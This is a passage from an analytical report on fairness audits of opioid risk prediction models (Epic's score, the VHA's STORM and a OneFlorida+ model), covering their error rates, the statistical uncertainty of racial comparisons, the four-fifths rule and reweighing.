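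Audits elsewhere are scarce. In their 2026 review, Frimpong and Hlormenu found more fairness research on opioid use disorder than on alcohol or cannabis, but the Wisconsin screener was the only deployed AI tool they identified for any of the three. Zhu and colleagues, also writing in 2026, write that these tools are rarely tested in Black and Native American patients, although both groups have high overdose death rates. Their main example is the Thompson audit, published five years earlier.

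Researchers are now fine-tuning general language models to find opioid misuse in emergency department notes. These models process whole sentences, so they could learn to distinguish "denies heroin use" from "uses heroin". They also process words that the Chicago classifier discarded. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians more often describe Black patients as "noncompliant" or "agitated", and warn that a model may learn to treat such words as signs of overdose risk. In an opioid screener, this could produce more false positives among Black patients, whereas the 2021 audit found more false negatives, so an audit that checked only one of these error rates could miss the problem.

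## Two opioid risk scores in use: Epic's and the Veterans Health Administration's

The Wisconsin screener looks for opioid misuse already evident in a patient's notes. Epic's Opioid Risk Score and STORM, the Veterans Health Administration (VHA) tool, predict risk over the next year. In a 2026 test, Epic's score flagged only 8% of the patients who went on to have an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder. STORM catches about half of the overdoses and suicide-related events it is meant to predict, largely because the VHA can act on a much larger share of its patients. The same STORM score does not seem to indicate the same risk for veterans of different races.

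### What Epic's score predicts

Epic introduced the Opioid Risk Score in 2019, according to Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*. The score estimates the chance that a primary care patient will overdose or be diagnosed with opioid use disorder within a year. Epic trained it on records from 2015 to 2018. Nicole Fitzgerald, a Columbia University researcher who studies drug trends, told Filter that records from those years don't match today's opioids and how people use them.

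Epic designed the high-risk threshold so that clinicians should expect about one in ten flagged patients to have an event. Neither Filter nor the abstract of the 2026 test gives the cutoff score.

Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of Epic's risk of opioid abuse and overdose model*, tested the score at three health systems, two of them rural (in Pennsylvania and along the Minnesota–North Dakota border) and one in Minneapolis. The study used records from 704,764 patients aged 18 to 75 who visited one of 92 primary care clinics between April 2021 and December 2022 and had no diagnosis of opioid use disorder. It took each patient's first score in that period and checked whether they were diagnosed with opioid use disorder or had an opioid overdose in the next 12 months. This table is based on the published counts, and its total is four patients higher than the reported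 one.

| | Diagnosis or overdose | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 185 | 2,480 | 2,665 |
| Not flagged | 2,177 | 699,926 | 702,103 |
| Total | 2,362 | 702,406 | 704,768 |

The software flagged fewer than four patients in every thousand and missed 92% of those who had an event (the false negative rate). Its positive predictive value was 6.9%, or about one in 14, short of the one in ten that Epic planned for. Flagged patients were still about 22 times as likely to have an event as unflagged ones.

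### Good ranking and missed cases

The score had an AUC of 0.815, well above the 0.70 of Epic's readmission model, and Hooker and colleagues call this excellent. On average, a patient who had an event scored higher than 81.5% of the patients who did not. The other 18.5%, about 130,000 of 702,406 people, scored higher than that patient. With only 2,665 flags, the score missed most patients with events, even though they ranked fairly high.

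A rough calculation can estimate how much a lower threshold would raise the false positive rate. It assumes that the scores of patients with and without an event follow bell curves of equal width, spaced to give an AUC of 0.815. At Epic's false positive rate, these curves predict a sensitivity of 7.7%, close to the observed 7.8%. The assumption therefore seems safe near the current threshold and less certain further away.

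| Patients flagged | Events caught, of 2,362 | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,665 (observed) | 185 (8%) | 2,480 | 6.9% |
| 7,400 | 340 (14%) | 7,000 | 4.6% |
| 36,000 | 830 (35%) | 35,000 | 2.3% |
| 71,000 | 1,170 (49%) | 70,000 | 1.6% |
| 237,000 | 1,890 (80%) | 235,000 | 0.8% |

Catching half of the events would require flagging about one patient in ten. The average clinic would go from 29 flagged patients to nearly 780, and about 765 of those would not have an event in the following year. Each extra event caught would bring about 70 extra false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged patients. A nurse could reasonably ask 60 people a few questions to find one in danger, but it would not be reasonable to take pain medication away from 60 people for the same purpose. Fitzgerald warned that a false positive in the health record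 can lead to stigma or a refusal to treat pain.

Stephanie Hooker told Filter that one correct flag in ten is already too few for a busy clinician, and that the missed cases worry her more. Raising the model's threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cases, and lowering it would do the opposite. Even with an AUC of 0.90 and the same number of false alarms, the bell curves give a sensitivity of 19%, so the score would still miss about four events in five. Both problems are hard to fix because only 0.3% of these patients had an event.

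Hooker and colleagues also describe the score as poorly calibrated because it underestimated risk for the patients who had events, but a well-calibrated score would do the same. When an event is this rare and hard to predict, most of the people who will have one look much like everyone else, so a calibrated model gives them low risks. One in 14 flagged patients had an event, fewer than the one in ten that Epic's design implied, which is some evidence that the score instead overestimates risk.

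The label adds uncertainty because clinicians leave many cases of opioid use disorder uncoded. If a tenth of the 2,480 false alarms were patients who had the disorder but no code, the actual positive predictive value would be about 16%. Uncoded cases among unflagged patients would matter more, because there are over 260 times as many unflagged patients as false alarms. If 1% of the unflagged patients had an uncoded disorder, the score's sensitivity would fall from 8% to below 5%.

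The abstract gives no results by race, sex, age or income. Such results would have been imprecise, because a group with a tenth of the events would have about 18 flagged cases, and its sensitivity could lie between about 4% and 11%. As with LACE, comparing false negative rates would hide a large gap. If the score flagged 8% of one group's events and 4% of another's, the ratio of their false negative rates would be 1.04. An auditor should compare sensitivities and positive predictive values instead.

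### Diagnosis and overdose as one outcome

Epic's score combines a new diagnosis of opioid use disorder and an overdose into one outcome. Hooker pointed out to Filter that this excludes everyone who already has the diagnosis, because they have already had one of the two events. Patients with the diagnosis who have stopped treatment may be at high risk of an overdose, but the 2026 test does not cover them.

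Combining the outcomes also hides which one the score can predict. If 2,000 of the 2,362 events were diagnoses and 362 were overdoses, for example, the score could have flagged 185 of the diagnoses and none of the overdoses, and the published results would be the same. Clinicians would also respond to the two risks differently. They would talk with a patient who likely has an undiagnosed disorder and perhaps offer buprenorphine, but for a patient at high risk of overdose, they would make sure there is naloxone at home and check what else the patient takes.

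Combining diagnoses and overdoses into one outcome can also make comparisons between groups misleading. If clinicians underdiagnose one group, overdoses, which are harder to overlook, will make up a larger share of its recorded events. A score that predicts diagnoses better than overdoses would miss a larger share of that group's events, and an auditor who saw only the combined rate could not tell why. Filter suggested that Epic could build separate models for the two outcomes.

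### Who gets a STORM score

STORM estimates a patient's chance of an overdose or a suicide-related event in the next year. It uses opioid use disorder as an input rather than predicting it, so it can score patients who already have the diagnosis, whom Epic's combined outcome leaves out.

The VHA built the model from the electronic health records of 1,135,601 patients, nearly everyone with a VHA opioid prescription in 2010. It is a logistic regression that allows for differences between medical centers. *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* (Chinman, Gellad and colleagues, 2019) lists the inputs as demographics, earlier overdoses and suicide-related events, prescriptions, mental illness, substance use disorders and other medical conditions. The demographic inputs include age and sex but not race. The software recalculates every score overnight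 and sorts patients into low, medium, high and very high risk. McElfresh and colleagues reported that, as of 2023, the VHA had updated the model only once, with data from 2014 and 2015.

In the original data, the 100,000 patients with the highest scores (8.8% of all patients) included 50.2% of those who had an event, according to AHRQ's *Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) Shows Promise* (2022). AHRQ also says the model wrongly identified 7.9% of these 100,000 patients, but this figure is consistent with the others only if it is the false positive rate among all patients without an event. On that reading, about 2% of all patients had an event, as did about 12% of those with the highest scores.

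STORM probably does not rank patients better than Epic's score. Ward, Weeda and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced models for improved prediction of opioid-related overdose and suicide events*, rebuilt STORM with VHA and Medicare data from 2014 to 2019 and got an AUC of 0.77. STORM finds half of the events because the 100,000 patients are a large share of those it scores, and because events are about six times as common among veterans on opioids as among Epic's primary care patients.

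That higher base rate comes with a narrower population. Suda, Boyer and colleagues (2023), in *Opioid and High-Risk Prescribing Among Racial and Ethnic Minority Veterans*, found that 14.8% of veterans in a national sample based on 2018 records had received an opioid prescription. AHRQ notes that the tool also covers patients who had treatment for opioid use disorder in the past year. A veteran who uses street opioids and has neither a prescription nor a treatment record gets no score. Ward and colleagues cite research showing that veterans' overdose deaths rose from 14.5 to 21.1 per 100,000 person-years between 2010 and 2016. Among the veterans who died, the share who had received a prescription opioid in their last 90 days fell from 54% to 26% over the same years.

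### Overdose and suicide as one outcome

The VHA combined overdose and suicide-related events because clinicians can find it hard to tell a deliberate overdose from an accidental one. The overdoses need not involve opioids, and the suicide-related events include suicidal thoughts as well as attempts and deaths.

The risk of overdose rises with age, while the risk of a suicide-related event falls. Among the 1.7 million veterans Ward and colleagues studied, 12.3% of those over 65 had an overdose, compared with 4.5% of those under 30. For suicide-related events, the figures were 2.8% and 10.1%. Two veterans with the same STORM score may therefore face quite different dangers, and case reviewers can't tell which from the score alone.

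Ward and colleagues built a model that predicts the two outcomes separately but uses shared information about each patient for both. It also has more inputs, including chronic pain, urine tests and questionnaires on depression. Its AUC was 0.84. Its 100,000 highest scores covered 72% of suicide-related events, compared with about 50% for the rebuilt STORM, but it was no better on overdoses (49% against 50%).

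Part of the gain came from flagging more people. The two high-risk lists combined produced about 161,000 flags, compared with 100,000 from the rebuilt STORM. The new model caught 3,200 more patients with events and raised 58,000 more false alarms, about 18 for each extra patient caught. Ward and colleagues consider this acceptable because they think a false alarm adds little or no risk to the patient. That may be right for a tool that leads to a case review. McElfresh and colleagues were more concerned about opioid flags in general, because a prescriber or pharmacist who overestimates a patient's risk may cut off treatment.

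### The trial of mandated case reviews

In March 2018 the VHA ordered its medical centers to review the care of every opioid patient whom STORM rated very high risk. At first that meant a predicted risk above 16.56%, the top 1% of scores nationally. A team with expertise in areas such as pain and mental health looks at the patient's risk factors, prescriptions and safety measures, and decides whether to change the patient's care. Chinman and colleagues' examples of changes are a referral to a pain specialist and a naloxone kit. The team records the review in a standard note.

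The VHA then tested whether it would help to include more patients by lowering the cutoff to 6.09%, the top 5% of scores. In a stepped-wedge trial, all 140 medical centers switched to the new cutoff, with chance deciding whether they did so in February or August 2019. Staff did not know which group their center was in. The trial compared patients whose scores fell between the old and new cutoffs, 32,197 from before their center's switch and 11,845 from after it, and followed them for 127 days.

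| | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Had a case review | 4.2% | 29.8% |
| Had any serious adverse event on record | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Died of any cause | 6.7% | 6.9% |

The VHA had hoped for fewer serious adverse events, the hypothesis in the trial's registration (ISRCTN's *Evaluation of a Veterans Health Administration tool and policy*), but the rate did not change. The trial counted nine kinds of event, and much of the total was accidental falls, which affected 7.3% of patients. Reviews may also have led to more appointments, where clinicians recorded events they would otherwise have missed.

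The encouraging result was that the odds of dying were 22% lower under the wider mandate (95% confidence interval 6% to 35% lower), after adjustment for calendar month, medical center and patient characteristics. Death is a good outcome to measure because the VHA records it whether or not the patient comes to an appointment. But the researchers added it to the analysis after the trial had begun, and the raw death rates were nearly identical. A stepped-wedge trial has to adjust for time because patients under the new policy come later, so the finding depends on how well the adjustment worked.

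The size of the effect is also hard to explain through case reviews alone. Lowering the odds of death by 22% would cut a death rate of 6.7% to about 5.3%, or 1.4 fewer deaths per 100 patients. The wider mandate led to reviews for about 26 more patients in every 100. If the reviews accounted for the whole effect, they prevented 1.4 of the roughly 1.7 deaths expected among those 26 patients, or about 80%. Conversations about prescriptions are unlikely to prevent that many, especially as many of these patients were probably dying of cancer or other illnesses. At the weak end of the confidence interval, the reviews would have to prevent about a fifth of the deaths, which is more plausible. The "very high" label may also have changed how prescribers treated patients who never had a formal review.

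The mandate probably did not harm the patients it newly covered, and it may have saved some lives. That is still better evidence than exists for most of the flags in use. It also matters for the racial comparison, because if reviews help, a veteran whose risk STORM underestimates loses a chance of that help.

### Outcomes at the same score

A 2023 study compared veterans of different races who had nearly the same STORM score. According to The Incidental Economist's *VHA’s Risk Prediction Model*, a summary from the VHA research center that ran the study, the sample included 84,473 veterans with opioid prescriptions between April 2018 and March 2019. About 65% were White, 20% Black and 8% Hispanic. All had scores between 4.20% and 6.09%, just below the trial's wider cutoff. The researchers left out patients with higher scores because a case review might have affected their outcomes.

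This is a test of calibration within groups, in one narrow band. Black veterans were less likely than White veterans to have a recorded overdose or suicide-related event in the next six months. Black, Hispanic and Asian veterans were also less likely to die. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for medical center, age and sex.

If the results are taken at face value, STORM overstates Black veterans' risk relative to that of White veterans. With one cutoff for everyone, the VHA would then review some Black veterans whose real risk is lower than that of White veterans it passes over. LACE did not show this problem in the rough check of flagged patients in Maryland, where Black patients returned to the hospital slightly more often than White patients. Three things could explain STORM's results.

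#### Overprediction

The model may give some inputs too much weight for Black veterans. Before the study began, White veterans in the sample had more overdoses and suicide-related events than Black veterans, yet the two groups had the same scores, so other inputs must have made up the difference. Emergency visits are a plausible candidate, since they feed into the score and Black veterans had the most of them. If Black veterans more often go to an emergency department for problems that others take to a clinic, each visit would add more to their score than their overdose risk warrants. About two-thirds of the sample was White, and if the patients whose records trained the model were similar, its weights mostly reflect how emergency visits relate to risk in White veterans. The study did not test this directly.

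#### Under-recording

STORM's outcome depends on what VHA staff record, and suicidal thoughts are recorded only if someone asks about them. There is some evidence that records are less complete for Black veterans. HMP Global Learning Network reported on a 2018–2019 survey in which 77.9% of White veterans, 62.0% of Black veterans and 61.1% of Hispanic veterans had a provider who knew their medical history. White veterans also had more complete medical records.

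Under-recording would have to be large to explain the whole gap. Suppose that 3.0% of White veterans and 2.4% of Black veterans in the band had a recorded event. If their true risks were equal and White veterans' records were complete, the VHA would be missing a fifth of Black veterans' events. But White veterans' records are probably incomplete, because White veterans are more likely to get care outside the VHA. If their records missed a tenth of their events, Black veterans' records would have to miss 28%. Because of this outside care, The Incidental Economist suggests that the study may have understated the gap.

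Incomplete records would also affect the scores, since a Black veteran whose earlier overdose was never recorded gets a STORM score that is too low. Such patients would be at higher risk than White veterans with the same score, which would hide overprediction rather than create it.

Deaths do not have this problem, since the VHA records them for everyone, and Black veterans had fewer deaths too. But all-cause mortality is a poor check on a model of overdose and suicide, because most deaths among these patients probably come from other illnesses. Even if STORM were perfectly calibrated for overdoses, death rates could differ between the groups because of cancer or heart disease.

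#### Age

Age accounts for part of the difference in mortality. When the researchers split the sample at 65, Black veterans had significantly lower odds of dying than White veterans only among those 65 and over. Hispanic veterans had lower odds in both age groups, so age cannot fully explain the difference for them.

STORM is also least accurate for the older group. Ward and colleagues found that the rebuilt version was 4.9% less accurate for veterans over 65, who made up nearly 39% of the patients. Overdose becomes more common with age and suicide-related events less so, so a single score averages two different patterns, which may suit some groups of older veterans better than others. The study's summary breaks down only the deaths by age, so it does not show whether the gap in recorded overdoses and suicide-related events is also confined to older veterans.

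Overprediction seems the most likely main cause of the gap in recorded events. Under-recording may contribute, but it would have to be severe to explain the whole gap, and White veterans' outside care would have the opposite effect. The mortality gap is weaker evidence about STORM because it also reflects age and illnesses that the model was never meant to predict. Researchers could test this further with data like those Ward and colleagues assembled, which link VHA records to Medicare claims and causes of death, by counting overdoses treated elsewhere and separating overdose deaths from other deaths.

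### The VHA's own audits

The VHA began its own work on STORM's fairness in 2019. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* (List, Palevsky and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit that used the 2014 records of 4,214,579 VHA patients to predict events in 2015. The numbers of false negatives and false positives per true positive differed by race and ethnicity, as did the false omission rate, which is the share of unflagged patients who have an event. The audit used anonymized data that lacked some of STORM's inputs, so its results may not match those of the live tool.

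A group with fewer events tends to have more false positives per true positive and a lower false omission rate, even if every score is correct. The differences the VHA found could therefore come from unequal base rates, miscalibration, or both.

Other accounts conflict. McElfresh and colleagues, some of whom work at the VHA center that developed the audit, reported worse performance for veterans who were older, non-white or female. Ward and colleagues found that the rebuilt STORM performed slightly better for Black veterans and for women. Both findings can be true, because a model can rank Black veterans as well as it ranks White ones and still give them scores that are too high, and the two teams studied different patients in different years.

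By late 2023 the VHA was extending its audit to events in 2018 and 2019, partly because some groups, such as Native American veterans, had been too small to judge. It was also considering separate models or cutoffs for each race. If the 2023 study is right about overprediction, cutoffs set at the same actual risk would be higher for Black veterans than for White veterans, so fewer Black veterans would be reviewed. This would help them if a flag mostly leads doctors to withhold pain treatment, but hurt them if the lower death rate in the trial was real.

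## A model trained on OneFlorida+ records that passed its fairness test

The Veterans Health Administration could not judge STORM's errors for some groups of veterans because the groups were too small. A newer opioid model has the same problem. In March 2026 Al Faysal and colleagues reported that it passed a fairness test, with acceptably similar error rates for Black and white patients. That result depends on about 66 Black patients with the outcome, too few to distinguish a model with similar error rates for both groups from one that misses Black patients much more often.

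### What the model predicts

OneFlorida+ is a research network that pools health records and insurance claims for 26 million people in Florida, Georgia, Alabama and Arkansas. The team selected 182,083 adults who had at least one visit in an electronic health record and a first outpatient opioid prescription between October 2017 and September 2022. It excluded people with cancer, people in hospice care, and anyone with an earlier overdose or any recorded substance use disorder. Excluding people with substance use disorders removes many people at high risk. Among the veterans with opioid codes described earlier, two-thirds had another drug addiction.

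The team divided each patient's follow-up into three-month periods. The model uses the records from one period to estimate the chance that a clinician will enter a first diagnosis code for opioid use disorder in the next. Because the label depends on these codes, it misses everyone whose disorder is never coded. The model updates its estimate every three months, as a clinic might do in practice.

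The researchers trained four kinds of model on a third of the patients, using 183 candidate predictors, refined them on another third and tested them on the rest. Gradient boosting, the family of methods that includes XGBoost, had the highest AUC, 0.879, with only 75 of the predictors. Elastic net, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, had an AUC of 0.872. The strongest predictors in the gradient boosting model included age, outpatient visits, pain diagnoses, other illnesses and opioid prescriptions. Older patients tended to get lower scores, and patients with more outpatient visits got higher ones.

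### Accuracy in Florida and Pennsylvania

In the test group, 323 patients received a first diagnosis in the three months that the team used to compare risk groups, a base rate of 0.53%. The 6,696 patients in the top tenth of risk scores included 218 of the 323 cases, so the false negative rate was 32%. The positive predictive value was 3.26%, or about 30 false alarms for each case identified.

Al Faysal and colleagues consider this acceptable if a flag leads to closer follow-up or a medication review, but not if it leads a doctor to refuse a prescription. Their estimate of the model's usefulness depends on the same condition. They calculated net benefit, which is the number of cases caught minus a weighted count of false alarms. With about 110 false alarms offsetting one caught case, the model achieved about half the benefit of a perfect one. If 30 false alarms offset one caught case, flagging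 the top tenth has no net benefit.

The article gives a second case rate for the top tenth, 9.51%, which cannot be right. At that rate, the 6,696 flagged patients would include about 637 cases, nearly twice as many as the whole test group had. The figure fits the top 1% of scores, which contained 52 cases. The article's claim that the top tenth had at least 14 times the case rate of lower-risk groups depends on this figure. With 3.26%, the rate is about five times that of the next tenth (0.67%). In their June 2025 preprint, Al Faysal and colleagues gave a third rate, 15.06%. They also reported that 89 patients would need to be evaluated per case, but a rate of 15.06% would mean about seven.

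The model at first overestimated risk, so the team corrected its probabilities. The corrected Brier score of 0.01 is weak evidence of calibration, since predicting 0.53% for everyone would score about 0.005. The calibration slope of 0.98 is better evidence.

The external validation used 2018 to 2020 records from 129,215 patients at UPMC, a large Pennsylvania health system. The AUC fell to 0.756, and the positive predictive value for the top tenth of patients by predicted risk fell to 2.52%. Al Faysal and colleagues describe this as good performance, which is fair for a model that wasn't retrained. Given UPMC's base rate of 0.58%, the top tenth included only about 43% of cases, down from 68% in Florida. The Florida test patients came from the same network and years as the training patients, so the UPMC result is a better guide to how the model would perform at a new hospital.

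### The results of the fairness test

The team flagged the top tenth of scores and compared error rates between groups. It counted any parity ratio outside 0.80 to 1.25 as a significant disparity.

| Groups compared | Ratio of false negative rates | Ratio of false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Black to white | 1.23 | 1.03 |
| One sex to the other | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| Age 18–34 to 65 and over | 0.74 | 0.91 |

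The abstract reports acceptable false negative rates across race, age and sex, but the age ratio is outside the acceptable range. The model missed patients aged 65 and over about a third more often than patients aged 18 to 34. The gap is probably not just chance, because the older group also had the higher false negative rate at UPMC. A lower base rate among older people would explain the extra misses. But it should also have given them fewer false positives, and they had slightly more. The model may separate cases from non-cases less well at older ages. Its AUC ranged from 0.833 to 0.909 across age groups. Some of the older "cases" may also be pain patients who were given the wrong code, and the model was right not to flag them.

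The false negative rate was higher among Black patients at most thresholds, not only at the one the team tested. Al Faysal and colleagues acknowledge that the model may underidentify Black patients with opioid use disorder, and they suggest ways to correct this. The pattern across thresholds is weaker evidence than it seems because every threshold involves the same few Black patients. A patient with the disorder who has a very low score is missed at all of them.

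### Where the 0.80 limit comes from

The limit comes from hiring guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and other agencies adopted in 1978 (current text in EEOC, 2024). The guidelines concern the share of applicants an employer selects from each race, sex or ethnic group. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it comes from small numbers and could be chance. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period.

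Al Faysal and colleagues took their range from *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), which introduced free software for auditing models. The software lets users choose how far a ratio may fall below 1, and the paper gives the "80% rule" as one example. The upper limit of 1.25 is 1 divided by 0.80, so the test result does not depend on which group is the numerator. The hiring rule has no upper limit because it always compares a group with the one that has the highest rate.

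Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object to this borrowing. They found no evidence that any field outside employment had adopted the rule, and they say that even in employment cases American courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. They also criticize the Aequitas software for applying the limits to other measures, such as false positive rates. Six of the seven fairness tools they reviewed suggested an 80% threshold, which helps explain why the limit is so common. The hiring rule itself may be dropped, since the commission has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

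The 0.80 threshold has no clinical basis, and the software's version leaves out the original warning about small numbers. These problems don't make 0.80 a bad choice for a hospital.

### How uncertain the ratio of 1.23 is

Al Faysal and colleagues did not report a confidence interval for the ratio, but their other figures allow an estimate. Of the 218 cases in the top tenth, 41 were Black patients, 171 were white and 6 belonged to other groups. The group totals must add up to 323 cases and produce a ratio of 1.23. If the other groups had 10 cases, then 66 cases were Black patients and 247 were white. Other plausible assumptions change these totals by only a few patients.

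| | Black patients | White patients | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 66 | 247 | | |
| Flagged (sensitivity) | 41 (62%) | 171 (69%) | 0.90 | 0.73 to 1.10 |
| Missed (false negative rate) | 25 (38%) | 76 (31%) | 1.23 | 0.86 to 1.77 |

The standard method for such an interval works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

√(1/25 − 1/66 + 1/76 − 1/247) = 0.184.

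Multiplying 0.184 by 1.96 gives 0.361, and e^0.361 is 1.43. The interval runs from 1.23 divided by 1.43 to 1.23 multiplied by 1.43. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 25 missed Black patients.

The data are therefore consistent with the model missing Black patients anywhere from somewhat less often than white patients to 77% more often. The interval includes both 1 (no gap) and 1.25 (the limit for passing). If the model had missed one more Black patient, 26 instead of 25, the ratio would have been 1.28 and the model would have failed.

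The test could reliably detect only a large gap. The difference would have been statistically significant only if the model had missed at least 29 of the 66 Black patients, a ratio of 1.43. If the true ratio were 1.25, a sample of this size would produce a significant result only about one time in four. The test would almost certainly have detected a gap as large as the Chicago classifier's, which had a ratio of 1.9.

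The pass-or-fail rule is unreliable with so few cases. A model with a true miss rate of 31% in both groups would fail more than a quarter of the time by chance, and one with a true ratio of 1.4 would pass about a quarter of the time. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) cites surveys that describe auditors ignoring uncertainty and, as a result, treating random variation as bias or overlooking real harm. It recommends reporting confidence intervals, but warns that bootstrapping, the method used in the Chicago audit, becomes unreliable in extremely small groups.

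In contrast, the ratio between the sexes' false positive rates is 1.18, with an interval of about 1.13 to 1.24. The difference is almost certainly real, since the ratio comes from thousands of false positives. Both this ratio and the racial one pass the rule, but only this one is well measured.

Audits of readmission models can have the same problem. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes a comparison of a model's sensitivity for diabetes readmissions by race, based on 43 readmissions in one group and 31 in the other. The study reran several models under different numerical settings, such as the precision of the computer's arithmetic, and checked whether their fairness verdicts changed. Of the 17 verdicts whose confidence interval contained the pass mark, 6 changed under one set of conditions, while none of the other 43 verdicts did. By that standard, the OneFlorida+ verdict on race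 is fragile, because its confidence interval also contains the pass mark.

The team already had more cases, which would narrow the interval. Over the whole follow-up, 1,452 patients in the test group received a diagnosis, of whom perhaps 300 were Black. Fitting the interval inside the accepted range takes about 220 Black cases, even if the measured ratio is exactly 1. Using every three-month period would be like using the longer record that the hiring guidelines recommend. The article does not make clear that the ratio of 1.23 came from the 323 cases and not from the larger set. If it came from the larger set, its interval would be about 1.04 to 1.46, so the racial gap would be statistically significant and the true ratio could still be above 1.25.

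### If the limit applies to sensitivity

The same errors give a ratio of 1.23 for false negative rates, which nearly fails the test, and 0.90 for sensitivities, which passes easily. The groups differ by seven percentage points on both measures, but seven points is a larger fraction of a 31% false negative rate than of a 69% sensitivity. Watkins and colleagues make the general point that the ratio changes when an auditor counts the opposite outcome.

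The model could have missed 29 of the 66 Black patients and still passed with the 0.80 limit on sensitivity, but no more than 25 with the 1.25 limit on false negative rates. For LACE in Maryland, the sensitivity test was the stricter one. LACE missed most readmissions, so it passed on false negative rates and failed on sensitivity. The OneFlorida+ model's results would shift in that direction at UPMC. If it missed 57% of white cases there, it could miss 71% of Black cases and still pass a test of false negative rates, although its sensitivity for Black patients would be only two-thirds of that for white patients.

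Taken literally, the hiring rule would compare the share of each group that the model flagged, rather than either measure. Because 97% of flagged patients were false positives, the ratio of those shares must be close to the ratio of false positive rates, 1.03, so the model would pass easily. When a flag brings help, sensitivity comes closest to the rule's purpose, because it is the share of people who need help that the model selects. Saleiro and colleagues also advise auditors to focus on missed cases when the response is meant to assist.

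A difference in percentage points avoids the choice. For every 100 patients in each group who will receive a diagnosis, the model missed about 7 more Black patients than white patients, with a confidence interval from 6 fewer to 20 more. A clinic doesn't need a rule about hiring to judge whether 20 more would be tolerable.

Changing the threshold can also reverse the result. In the top 1% of scores, the model identified 13 Black patients and 35 white patients, or about 20% of the cases among Black patients and 14% among white patients. The sensitivity ratio of 1.39 favors Black patients and is outside the accepted range. With only 13 Black patients identified, the difference is probably due to chance, which is a reason to be cautious about results at any single threshold.

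### Missing race and the Pennsylvania test

Before training the model, the team filled in missing race with the most common category, white. Race was a predictor in the version that scored 1.23, so that version treated Black patients with no recorded race as white. People of other or unknown race made up 8.9% of the test group but only 2.8% of the cases in the top tenth. They may have had fewer diagnoses, or the audit may also have counted some of them as white.

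If the study counted patients with no recorded race as white, the racial gap is probably larger than it looks. Suppose 10 of the 247 white cases were Black patients with no recorded race, and the model missed 4 of them, about the same proportion as among other Black patients. Counting them as Black raises the ratio from 1.23 to 1.26, and the model fails the fairness test. Like Epic's readmission model, this one treats an unrecorded diagnosis as absent, so it is more likely to miss patients who get most of their care elsewhere.

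The researchers compared false negative and false positive rates with and without race as a predictor, but they published the ratio only for the model that included race. They reported AUCs by age, sex and ethnicity but not by race, which would help explain the gap. In the estimated counts, Black patients had a slightly lower base rate than white patients (0.49% against 0.59%). This could raise their false negative rate without any fault in the scores, but it should also have lowered their false positive rate, which was about the same as white patients'. The model may therefore rank Black patients slightly less accurately, or the gap may be due to chance.

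The external validation cannot settle the question. Al Faysal and colleagues report that error rates at UPMC were similar across race, but 90% of the patients there were white. At the average diagnosis rate, the 10,833 Black patients would have had about 63 cases, roughly as many as in Florida. With so few cases, even if the measured ratio of false negative rates were exactly 1, its confidence interval would run from about 0.80 to 1.25, the whole accepted range.

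### The team's earlier Medicare model

Several of the same researchers had already built a similar model from insurance claims. Lo-Ciganic, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Using machine learning to predict risk of incident opioid use disorder*, studied 361,527 people in traditional Medicare who had an opioid prescription between 2011 and 2016. The label was based on either a diagnosis code or starting methadone or buprenorphine for addiction. Two of the researchers are named as inventors in a patent filing for using such an algorithm in Medicare.

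| | Medicare model (2020) | OneFlorida+ model (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.874–0.882, depending on the method | 0.879 |
| Cases in the comparison period | 360 (0.30%) | 323 (0.53%) |
| Patients in the top tenth of scores | 15.8% | 11.0% |
| Cases caught in the top tenth | 51% | 68% |
| Positive predictive value of the top tenth | 0.96% | 3.26% |

The AUCs are almost identical, but the newer model's flags were more than three times as likely to be correct, partly because the base rate was higher in Florida and partly because the model caught more cases while flagging fewer people. The Medicare article has the same kind of inconsistency as its successor. It gives the top tenth's case rate as 3.01%, which would mean about 570 cases, but there were only 360.

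The team lists its fairness analysis among the improvements on the Medicare work. A racial comparison in 2020 would have been even less certain, since the 11,132 Black people in the Medicare test group would have had only about 33 cases at the average rate. But the Medicare study used a 5% random sample of beneficiaries. The full claims files would contain about 20 times as many people, enough to measure a racial gap in false negative rates fairly precisely, at least among older patients.

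## Attempts to make the error rates more equal

Al Faysal and colleagues measured a racial gap in their opioid model and suggested ways to narrow it. Other teams have applied such methods to opioid and readmission models. A developer can change how much each patient's record counts before training, penalize differences between groups during training, or adjust the threshold afterwards. Each method can shrink a gap, but in the published experiments this usually raised the error rate for some group. Some of the largest reported gains depend on only a few patients.

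### Changing how much each record counts

Reweighing gives each training record a weight so that group and outcome are no longer linked in the data. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues tested it in a 2026 study of 366,825 episodes of outpatient treatment with medication for opioid use disorder. The episodes came from a national register of addiction treatment and ended between 2015 and 2019. One set of models predicted whether a patient would drop out.

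In the register, Black patients dropped out in 60.2% of episodes and white patients in 53.0%. The weight for each combination of group and outcome is the number of records expected if race and dropout were unrelated, divided by the actual number. The published counts give these weights:

| | Actual records | Expected if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, dropped out | 34,779 | 31,304 | 0.90 |
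| Black, did not drop out | 23,035 | 26,510 | 1.15 |
| White, dropped out | 163,842 | 167,317 | 1.02 |
| White, did not drop out | 145,169 | 141,694 | 0.98 |

After weighting, both groups have a dropout rate of 54.1%. During training, a mistake about a Black patient who stayed now counts more than a mistake about a Black patient who left, so the model becomes less likely to predict that Black patients will leave. But the seven-point difference in the register was real, so a model trained on the weighted records will tend to underestimate Black patients' risk of dropping out. If patients with high scores get extra support, some Black patients will lose it.

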